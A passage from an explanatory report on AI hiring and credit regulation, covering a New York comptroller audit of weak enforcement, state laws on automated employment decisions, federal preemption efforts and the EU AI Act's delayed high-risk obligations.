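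The New York State Comptroller's review in December 2025 is better evidence that enforcement failed. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but large fines have little effect if the city doesn't find the violations.

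An audit law would work better if every employer had to state whether it uses a screening tool. Audits should use the cut-off the employer actually uses, and inspectors should check a random sample of employers without waiting for complaints.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

Other states have mostly chosen to regulate discrimination, notices and record-keeping.

| State | Start date | Main requirements |
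|---|---|---|
| California, employment rules | October 2025 | No discrimination through automated tools; keep records for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No AI with discriminatory effects in employment; no postcodes as proxies for protected groups; tell workers about AI |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | No using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice, access and some rights to opt out of important automated decisions |
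| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, explanations and human review for important automated decisions |

Illinois has come closest to writing disparate impact into a law on AI. Under California's employment rules, a court can consider whether and how well an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to test. Mills calls Connecticut's provision on employer liability the strictest of any state's. It may change little, because employers have rarely been able to escape responsibility by blaming a tool they chose.

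Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with the narrower requirements in the table. The replacement should make it easier for applicants to learn why they were rejected, but it drops the general duty on companies to look for discrimination before it happens.

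The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order names Colorado's law specifically. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order doesn't excuse companies from complying.

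### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, and so avoids part of the argument over whether Workday is an agent. The provider must examine its training data for bias, test the system's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is using the system. Lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

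A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties as well. An employer that retrains a supplier's model on its own managers' hiring decisions, for example, could become responsible for any bias the retraining adds.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Companies that break these rules could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

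Applicants still have some protection during the delay, because existing EU law forbids indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. But it is still hard for an individual to prove that a model discriminated. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems in damages cases. Without that directive, a rejected applicant in Europe may have the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in the Workday case, who can describe how the software might discriminate but can't get the data to test whether it does.
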